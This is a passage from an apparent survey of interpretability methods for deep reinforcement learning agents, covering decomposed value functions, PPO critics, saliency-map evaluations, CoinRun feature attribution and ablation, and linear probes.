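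For the river-avoiding Frogger agent, a simple count is more informative than any of the clips. Of the 6,000 lives the agent lost in 2,000 test games, 3,604 were lost to cars, 2,396 to running out of moves, and none in the river. This firmly establishes that the agent tends to stay out of the river in games like these, but it provides no evidence about what the agent would do if the river were narrower or the logs wider.

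The count also does not show the cause of the behavior. Sequeira and Gervasio named the agent "Fear-water", but an agent that could not see the logs might have the same count. They had reason to reject poor vision as the explanation because they had given the agent the same vision as their best player and had themselves set the penalty for drowning.

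## What the value function says the agent expects

Clips and counts record what an agent has done, but many agents also predict future reward, using a critic or, in a Deep Q-Network, Q-values. A Q-value resembles a belief because it is about the future, can turn out wrong and may decide the next move. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, argues that agents implicitly compute beliefs about the future when they predict their rewards. If so, a single Q-value reveals very little about those beliefs.

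### Three futures with the same value

Suppose an agent in a maze gets 1 for cheese and −1 for a trap, either of which ends the episode. The discount is 0.9, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | What follows | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Cheese for certain, on the third step | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 |
| Ahead | A 90% chance of cheese on the second step, otherwise nothing | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 |
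| Right | On the first step, a 90.5% chance of cheese and a 9.5% chance of a trap | 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81 |

The Q-value combines rewards across time, chance and kinds of outcome into a single number. A Q-value of 0.81 could therefore mean that the agent expects a certain reward later or an uncertain one soon. Researchers have kept some of the information this loses by recording the expected states, the types of reward or the times at which rewards arrive.

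### Maps of expected states

Yau, Russell and Hadfield, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), train a second quantity alongside the Q-values. For each state s and action a, they keep a map H(s, a) with one entry for every state and action in the environment. An entry is the number of times the agent should expect to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The two update rules have the same form:

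Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a\* is the action with the highest Q-value there, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The second rule replaces the reward r in the first with 1(s, a), a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

In the coin corridor, going right from square 1 and going left from square 3 both have a Q-value of 0.81, but their maps differ. The first map has 1 for "right from square 1", 0.9 for "right from square 2" and 0.81 for "right from square 3". The second has 1 for "left from square 3" instead of "right from square 1", and the other two entries are the same. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that step and adding the results gives the Q-value of 0.81 for both maps, because only "right from square 3" earns a reward.

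Yau and colleagues prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, this equality holds at every stage of training, provided that rewards depend only on the state and action and that Q and H both start at zero. The equality is then true at the start, and it stays true because each update mixes old and new information in the same proportions on both sides. A neural network starts with random weights, so the equality is not guaranteed at the start. For deep networks, the only evidence that the method works is experimental.

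A map can show that an agent's expectation is mistaken. In blackjack, one agent trained on a small, fixed set of recorded games stopped taking cards too early. Its map gave too much weight to going bust after another card. Simulating the agent's play would show how often it actually went bust, but not what its training had led it to predict.

Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover such a map from Q-values after training. In their example, an agent first chooses between two actions that earn no reward. Each leads to a state where one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. Without discounting, both first actions have a Q-value of 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't show which path the agent expects to take. They conclude that the information has to be collected during training.

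This is right about Q-values alone, but researchers can usually also run the finished policy and record where it goes. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, first trained a policy for a taxi with limited fuel, then trained separate predictors of what would happen at each later step. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably collect its passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them by about step 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and collect the passenger only from about step 18. The predictors' average squared errors were below 0.001, but their worst errors were large. For one event, the worst error after actions the policy would not have chosen averaged 0.78 across ten runs. Predictions about those actions matter for explaining why the taxi did one thing and not another.

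A map learned afterwards estimates what the policy will bring about. Yau and colleagues' map shows how the Q-values arose, including any errors in the experience they were learned from, so it is more useful for finding a false expectation like the blackjack agent's.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each type of reward, such as cheese and traps, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. In the maze, the separate values would distinguish going right (0.905 for cheese, −0.095 for traps) from the other two actions, but not those two from each other.

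The difficult part is deciding which future each component should predict. In the hybrid reward architecture, an older method, each component predicts its own reward as if the agent will go on to take the best actions for that reward. Suppose an agent stands between food and water, each worth 1, and taking either ends the episode. Going to the food is worth 1 for food and 0 for water, a total of 1. If the agent waits a step, each component predicts 0.9, because the agent could still take that component's reward afterwards. Waiting therefore totals 1.8, which is more than the total for going to the food, so the agent waits for ever.

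Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), found a similar failure in a grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its components included a prediction of extra gold for every action except taking the treasure. They fix this by first finding the action with the highest total, then updating every component on the assumption that the agent will take that action. In the food and water example, this gives waiting a total of only 0.9. They prove that, when the values are stored in tables, the components converge to the correct values for the best policy.

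The gold prediction is a good test of what "the agent expects" means. It was false about this agent, which never collected the gold, but it helped to cause the agent's behaviour. The component had learned to predict what an agent pursuing only gold would get, and it may have been accurate about that. The agents in Septon and colleagues' user studies had components of this older kind, so the bars that participants saw showed the numbers the agents used to choose actions, but not necessarily the rewards they would collect.

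To explain a choice, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's components from another's and look for the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. If firing an engine is better by 5 for landing safely and 3 for speed, but worse by 4 for fuel, safe landing alone explains the choice because it outweighs the fuel. In a simulated lunar lander, hardly any of the difference between actions came from safe landing. Nearly all of it came from shaping rewards, which designers add to encourage progress, such as slowing down and approaching the landing pad. This is useful for the designers to know, but it doesn't show that slowing down is one of the lander's goals, since that is also how it lands safely. The components also revealed a plain error in agents trained by the older method, which predicted large positive values for rewards that could only be negative.

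### Splitting the value by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) separates expected rewards by when they arrive. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past a series of coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. Split by time step, these become 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down.

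Temporal reward decomposition gives a Deep Q-Network N + 1 outputs for each action instead of one. The first N are the expected discounted rewards for each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. Training corrects each output separately. The target for the first output is the reward the agent has just received. For each output between the first and the last, the target is the discounted value of the output one place earlier, computed for the next state. The target for the last output is the discounted sum of the last two outputs for the next state.

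With N = 3 in the coin corridor, the correct outputs for going right from square 2 are 0, 0.9, 0, 0. Shifting these one place to the right and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0, 0, 0.81, 0, the correct outputs for going right from square 1. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the outputs, the separate outputs did not converge to the correct values, which is unsurprising because infinitely many sets of numbers have the same sum.

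They retrained existing agents for three Atari games, using the original agents as teachers. With N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (the originals scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman (2,433). The higher scores may just be due to the extra training. Training ran about 10 per cent slower, at 248 steps a second instead of 274. The explanations are about the new agents, whose Q-values were close to the originals' but not identical.

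The separate outputs make three kinds of explanation possible. The first shows when the agent expects rewards. In Space Invaders, the predictions had sharp peaks every eight or nine steps, and the peaks were more blurred further into the future. If each reward is either 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.7 (after removing the discount) is also a 70 per cent chance of getting one. This doesn't hold for other reward schemes, where 0.7 might be a certain reward of 0.7. The second kind applies attribution to a single future reward. The third compares the rewards expected from two actions over time. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired immediately than if it waited, and the predictions were the same after that.

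People find it hard to work out an agent's goal from such predictions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. With a verbal summary and chart of the expected rewards, people were right 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the agent trained to lose a life, which people could recognise because its rewards were all negative. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. When the explanation was instead a set of videos of similar moments from the agent's training, people were right 53 per cent of the time.

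### Predictions that choose the action

A belief has to guide what the agent does, and the Q-values in a Deep Q-Network meet this requirement. If someone raises the Q-value for "left" above the others, the agent goes left. But only the differences between Q-values affect which action it chooses. Adding 10 to every Q-value would make the agent's predictions far too optimistic without changing its actions.

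The details these methods add have less influence on the agent. Yau and colleagues designed their map to leave the Q-values unchanged, so deleting it would not affect the agent. An agent with temporal reward decomposition adds up its outputs before choosing an action, so moving 0.5 from the output for the next step to the output for the tenth would change the explanation but not the choice. The same is true of moving an amount from gold to treasure in reward decomposition. These predictions affect the action only through their total, so evidence that the agent acts on the total is not evidence that it acts on a belief about when the reward will come.

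An agent may not base its decisions on the predictions used to explain it. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) address this by building an agent from two networks. The first predicts quantities that people have chosen, such as how much damage each type of unit will do to each base in a strategy game. The second computes the Q-values from these predictions alone. With 17 such quantities, the agent won nearly all its games against the opponent it trained with.

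The agent lost a game against an unfamiliar opponent by adding only one building to a lane under heavy attack, though it could afford a proper defence. It did predict that a stronger defence would help, but it gave more weight to the damage it might do in the other lane. The mistake was therefore at least partly in how the second network weighed the predictions, which is closer to a misplaced priority than to a false belief. Lin and colleagues suspect that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training. Each prediction covers what will happen if the agent takes an action and then follows its current policy, so it could become wrong if the policy changed, even if the game stayed the same.

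### Critics that only train the policy

An actor-critic agent does not use its critic to choose actions, so deleting the critic after training would not change its action probabilities. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues have extended reward decomposition to such agents. The resulting value components can help a designer see which rewards are driving training, but the trained policy does not use them to choose actions.

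The critic's target also changes during training. *TPPO* (2026) explains that when language models are trained on problems with right or wrong answers, the critic estimates how often the policy that produced the training examples would succeed from a given point, so each policy update changes the correct estimate.

Critics can be poor at estimating expected return. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied critics in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method. They stopped a language model at various points in its solutions to mathematics problems, had it finish many times from each point and counted the successes. The success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimate barely changed. In a grid game, the critic's estimates also became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

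Li and colleagues trace this partly to the training signal, which gives every point in a solution the same target R, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the critic's estimates are v₁ to v_T and their average is v̄, its average squared error is

(v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second term penalises any variation within a solution. With unlimited examples, the true success rates would still minimise the error, so the flatness is a failure of learning in practice. Correcting the critic at only three well-separated points per solution reduced its errors by 11 to 36 per cent.

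The policy nevertheless improved under ordinary PPO, from 43 to 70 per cent on one set of mathematics problems. This is possible because the critic only supplies a baseline. Training in this set-up compares the actual result with the critic's estimate, so a correct answer still makes the steps that led to it more likely, however crude the estimate is. *VinePPO* (2024) likewise found that PPO's critic ranked possible next steps at close to chance level for most of training. A researcher who treated the critic's estimates as the policy's beliefs would conclude that the model could barely distinguish which steps mattered, even though its policy had learned to take better ones. Langosco and colleagues also found that an actor and critic disagreed in CoinRun.

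The division between actor and critic is less clear when they share layers. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what changed when they gave the two separate networks in a set of video games. Compared with the shared features, the critic's features carried 324 per cent more information about whether one observation directly followed another, while the actor's carried 96 per cent less. The actor's features also carried 37 per cent more information about value than the shared ones had. An actor can therefore hold information about future reward without sharing layers with a critic, even when it lacks almost all of the critic's information about how the game unfolds.

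## Saliency maps, attribution and feature visualisation

A critic that puts the value of a frame at 0.95 may be responding to the coin, the wall behind it or the score in the corner of the screen. Attribution methods try to distinguish these possibilities by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A saliency map shows these estimates as a heatmap over the frame. Researchers can make one map for the critic's value estimate and another for the actor's choice of action, and the two often highlight different things.

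### Gradients and blurred patches

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive an output is to a small change in a pixel. If f is the output and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's score is the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ. Perturbation saliency makes a bigger change, such as covering part of the picture, and measures how much the output changes.

Gradient and perturbation maps can differ even in the corridor. Suppose a network subtracts the agent's square number from the coin's and goes right if the result is positive. With the agent in square 3 and the coin in square 4, the result is 4 − 3 = 1. The network finds the coin's number by multiplying the four entries in the coin grid by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding them up, so the gradients for those entries are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. The three empty squares therefore have nonzero gradients, because a coin there would change the result. Erasing the coin changes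 the result from 1 to −3, while erasing an empty square changes nothing, so a perturbation map of the coin grid marks only square 4. For the network with a constant that favours "right", both maps are blank. Saliency maps can therefore distinguish two networks that behave identically in training.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, devised a perturbation method for agents that play Atari video games. It blurs one small region of the latest frame:

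I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is highest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The saliency of that point is

S_actor = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_critic = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

where π is the list of the actor's scores for each action, before the network turns them into probabilities, and V is the critic's estimate. The first formula adds up the squared changes in all the scores. Covering the ball in a game with a grey square would remove the ball but also add edges that the network might respond to. A blur mostly makes the ball's position less certain.

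This saliency score squares the change in the network's output, so it doesn't show whether the output rose or fell. Erasing the coin in the corridor changes the output by 4, which gives a saliency of ½ × 4² = 8. A network that output the negative of this network's value, and so ran away from the coin, would have the same map.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method by training agents to imitate an expert player, with the expert's most likely move encoded in a few pixels at the top of each frame. Control agents got random pixels there instead. The two groups' play looked the same, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested. The maps also helped some of 31 students pick out the more robust agent. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong cue when researchers already know where to look.

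### Explanations drawn from heatmaps

Most saliency maps cannot be checked against a planted cue. One of Greydanus and colleagues' agents beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. That may be right, but changing how the opponent played would have tested it directly.

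Some authors have gone further and inferred what an agent knows from its saliency map. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp et al. (2019) found that the map for an agent playing a shooting game highlighted the path of its laser just before it hit an enemy. They suggested that the agent might know it would hit the target and was therefore moving on to the next one. The map would also be consistent with an agent that simply moves away from its own laser beams.

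In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could falsify such a claim.

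Atrey and colleagues propose that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game in a way that should leave the representation intact and check whether the map changes as it should if the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues used versions of two Atari games in which they could set the positions of objects directly, so the game drew each altered picture. Blurring, by contrast, produces pictures that the game would never draw, and the network's response to them may be arbitrary.

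The first test used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel in the wall of bricks, and the tunnel then lights up in saliency maps. If it lights up because the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks were moved left and more salient when they were moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a tunnel detector that works equally well everywhere. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

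In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early, so the policy did depend on the score. But the score's saliency changed over time much as it did in unaltered games, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27 for maps made by masking whole objects), so the maps did not show how the agent used the score.

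The third claim was that enemies close to the player are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. In maps made by blurring, saliency rose slightly as enemies came closer during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies on purpose, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13. Watching more games would not have exposed this mistake. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them.

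A later finding about Pong supports this conclusion. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that maps for ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. Yet when they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents did no better than random play.

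This alone doesn't prove that the agents ignored the ball, since a screen without an opponent was unlike anything in training. Delfosse and colleagues had better evidence that another agent largely ignored it. They had converted that agent into a decision tree over object positions, and its rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely left out the ball. The maps of the ordinary agents correctly marked the opponent's paddle as relevant, but a viewer would not have guessed from them that the agents could not play without it.

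### Benchmarks and replies

A saliency map may also depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned. To check this in image classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and seeing whether the map changes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied this check to five perturbation methods, using Deep Q-Networks trained on four games. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, although that layer has the most direct influence on the agent's decision. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the method's formula, which adds up changes in the scores of all actions. When they counted only the score of the action the agent chose, the maps depended much more on what the output layer had learned.

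Their second test starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers it a few pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient. If the map is accurate, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. They measured two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state. They also used two covers, solid black and random noise. Some of the average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better, were:

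| Output and cover | Black patches | Blurred patches | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black cover | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, noise cover | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black cover | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise cover | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

SARFA is designed to isolate what affects the chosen action in particular. The scores varied a great deal between frames, but the pattern is discouraging. Maps made with black patches scored nearly six times as high as a random map when the test covered regions with black, but lower than a random map when it covered them with noise. Maps made with grey patches showed the reverse pattern. These maps show which regions matter when blacked out or greyed out, and the two can disagree.

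Tests of saliency maps for image classifiers have the same weakness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that the results are sensitive to how much of the image the tester alters at once and what replaces the altered part.

All these tests are substitutes for knowing how the system works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, want to try attribution methods on a complex machine whose workings are fully known. They built a version of the Atari console that gradients can pass through, and it reproduced the memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tried. A researcher can now use a gradient to ask which byte of a game's program produced a given pixel, then check the answer. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown only that such tests are feasible. Passing them would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee that a method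 is right about a trained network.

Researchers still use saliency maps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) presents them, alongside reward decomposition, as a way to make an agent's decisions transparent. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use the maps more carefully in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up each object's saliency over 50 frames, track the totals through training and then check them against behaviour.

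In Breakout, agents trained with two methods based on Q-values ended up with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with two actor-critic methods. Three other saliency methods gave the same contrast. Changing the colour of the bricks made the Q-value agents fail almost completely at some stages of training but had little effect on the actor-critic agents. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to either group. The saliency totals had therefore pointed to a weakness that was not visible in the agents' ordinary scores.

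Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. These results don't contradict Atrey and colleagues, who advised testing what the maps suggest. The results also don't show what an agent uses an object for. For example, an agent that fails when the bricks change colour may have been aiming at the bricks or using them as a landmark.

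### Attribution inside a CoinRun network

In a 2020 study of CoinRun, Jacob Hilton and colleagues applied attribution deeper in the network. Their agent had to get past enemies, chasms and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin. It had no memory, so the game showed its speed in the top left corner of each frame. The only reward was a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, and the discount was 0.999 per step, so the critic's estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level.

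Instead of scoring pixels, they scored the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, using a method called integrated gradients. If a is the list of activations in that layer and F computes the value from them, the attribution is

a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels, averages each channel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the channel's activation. Suppose one channel has an activation of 2 for a coin and another has an activation of 1 for a buzzsaw. The value is 0.6 when both activations are zero. The coin channel adds 0.3 times its activation, up to a maximum of 0.3, and the buzzsaw channel subtracts 0.2 times its activation, so the value is 0.7. The coin channel's gradient is 0 at its actual level, because its contribution has already reached the maximum. But the gradient was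 0.3 for the first half of the way up, so it averages 0.15, and the channel's attribution is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. The buzzsaw channel's attribution is −0.2. The attributions add up to 0.1, which is the difference between 0.7 and 0.6.

Each position in the layer has 32 channels, which is too many to follow by eye. Hilton and colleagues collected attributions from a few thousand frames and simplified them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each list of numbers as a weighted sum of the same few patterns, with no negative weights. To handle negative attributions, they first separated them from the positive ones. Each pattern was close to a single channel. With four patterns, the features responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Factoring the activations also gave meaningful patterns, but the attributions were better at picking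 out the objects that affected the value.

Hilton and colleagues coloured each feature and replayed games with the colours laid over the screen. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually see why. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the saw, so it drifted too far right and could not avoid the saw when it came back into view.

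Hilton and colleagues also looked for moments when an action turned out unusually well or badly compared with the critic's estimate. At one moment, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, set off the buzzsaw feature. They call these errors hallucinations. The features can therefore be wrong, but these hallucinations were too brief to affect what the agent did.

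### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To find out whether the features affected behaviour, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. If v is the pattern for buzzsaws, they multiplied the weights of the following layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v before the next layer can use it. Because v was close to a single channel, the edit nearly amounted to disconnecting that channel. They then tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures.

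| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels and did no measurable damage to the agent's other skills. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra collisions with enemies moving right. The edits provide much stronger evidence than the maps because they changed what the actor did, whereas the maps only showed what affected the critic's estimate.

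The last row of the table shows how incomplete the edit was. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures by about 32 percentage points, while the edit raised them by only 12, about two-fifths as much. When Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure, they reached about half of the full effect before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. If they had concluded from the attributions that the agent detected buzzsaws through this feature alone, they would have been wrong about more than half of the effect.

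The buzzsaw feature comes fairly close to a belief in the minimal sense. It carries information about where buzzsaws are, it can be wrong, and removing it changes what the agent does. But it lasts only while the saw is on the screen, as the accident with the passing enemy shows.

### What a feature detects

People named the features by looking at pictures. Feature visualisation produces such pictures by finding inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. The usual method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation. It produces recognisable textures and shapes for networks trained on photographs, but for layers beyond the first in the CoinRun network, it produced only clouds of colour.

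Hilton and colleagues tried shifting the image between adjustments, penalising extreme colours and maximising different quantities, but none of this helped. Retraining the agent on more varied artwork and on noisy frames did not help either. They suspect that an agent can play CoinRun by detecting small arrangements of pixels, without much general visual ability. Such shortcuts work on the narrow range of frames that the game draws, but almost anything can trigger them outside that range. A search that starts from noise can leave the range and find patterns that activate the network but look like nothing in the game.

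Searching through real frames worked much better. The search ran a few thousand frames through the network and, for each feature, kept the patches that activated it most strongly. One set showed coins, for example, and another showed buzzsaws. The method works because it uses only frames the game can draw, but this also means that if two things always appear together in the game, the patches can't show which one the feature responds to.

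A feature can also respond to unrelated things in different parts of the screen. Hilton and colleagues searched each position separately and found that the coin feature also responded strongly to the speed indicator in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. "Coin detector" is therefore a fair name for the feature in most of the places where coins appear, but not in that corner.

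### The diversity hypothesis

The clearest features were in the layer that located objects, and CoinRun generates its game levels by rearranging objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features for things of a certain kind, such as objects, when its training varies those things enough, and not otherwise. An agent that sees only a few game levels can do well by memorising them, so training doesn't favour features that work more generally. Hilton and colleagues expect varied training to produce interpretable features often but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

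To test the idea, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers rated eight features of each agent by whether they responded consistently to the same objects and whether their effect on the value made sense. Averaging their figures gives:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
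| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The ratings rise substantially between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, and the lowest ratings at the bottom of the table are above the highest at the top. The agents trained on 100 levels finished nearly all of those levels, so they had not failed to learn. In one such agent, the value rose smoothly through each level and the features responded to irrelevant background objects, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left.

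The ratings are less reliable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 9 per cent. The raters weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the agent's value function was. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Even a perfectly measured trend would not show whether variety produces interpretable features directly or only because it makes agents generalise.

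A newer technique makes the scoring less subjective. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a policy's activations from a code in which most entries are zero. The researchers define concepts, such as which shape the agent selects, then measure how precisely each entry identifies the decisions where a concept applies. People still choose the concepts, so an entry that matches none of them would score badly even if it responded to a consistent pattern.

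### What attribution to the coin leaves open

Coins usually had positive attribution in Hilton and colleagues' agent, meaning that the coin feature raised the critic's estimate. The coin was always at the end of the level, so a critic that only estimated how near the agent was to finishing would also give a high value there. The positive attribution therefore does not by itself show that the agent wanted the coin.

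The sign and size of an attribution can also mislead when two things occur together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a critic whose estimate should rise by 2 per cent when it sees the end of the level, which has both a coin and a long wall. The critic could add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both methods would give the same estimates in every training level, but with the second, the critic would appear to value the coin three times as much and to dislike walls. Hilton and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why the buzzsaw feature sometimes had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it.

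In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents generally ran past a coin that was not at the end of the level. Those agents are not direct evidence about this one, because they were trained separately and played a different version of CoinRun. For one of their networks, Langosco and colleagues computed gradient maps of the critic's estimate, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Across 950 frames, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate.

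Hilton and colleagues blinded their agent to buzzsaws, and a researcher could do the same with the coin feature to test whether it steers the agent. The edited agent would have to be tested on levels where the coin is not at the end, because on ordinary levels it might still reach the coin by running to the end, even if it could no longer detect it.

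## Probing internal states for beliefs about the world

Probing tests whether a fact about the world, such as which end of the corridor the coin is at, can be decoded from the network's activations. Attribution traces a particular output of the network back to what influenced it. Richens and colleagues' method uses only the agent's choices.

### How to train a probe

Take the corridor in which the coin may be at either end and a cover hides it after the first step. To find out whether a recurrent agent remembers the coin's side, a researcher runs the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, saves its hidden state halfway through each one, and labels each saved state "left" or "right". The researcher then fits a small classifier, the probe, to 800 of these examples. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation z by a weight w, add up the results and convert the total into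 a probability:

p(right) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Fitting sets the probe's weights and the constant b but leaves the agent unchanged. The probe's score is its accuracy on the 200 examples not used for fitting.

Suppose this accuracy is 95 per cent. A second probe, trained only on the current observation, would get about 50 per cent because the cover hides the coin, so the first probe must be reading the agent's memory. When the coin is in plain view, the observation already contains its position, so a probe measures only whether the network has made that position easier to read. A network can lose or rearrange the information in its input but can never add to it, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

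A probe's results also depend on its capacity, which is how much it can compute for itself. Suppose one activation holds the number of the coin's square, and a probe receives this activation and a number x and has to decide whether the coin is in square x. The right answer is "yes" at one value of x and "no" on both sides of it. A linear probe's score can only rise or fall steadily as x increases, so it fails, even though the network stores the coin's position directly. A probe with a hidden layer would succeed. But a probe with enough capacity could also learn to work out the shortest route from a plain picture of a maze, and its success would show nothing about what the agent had computed.

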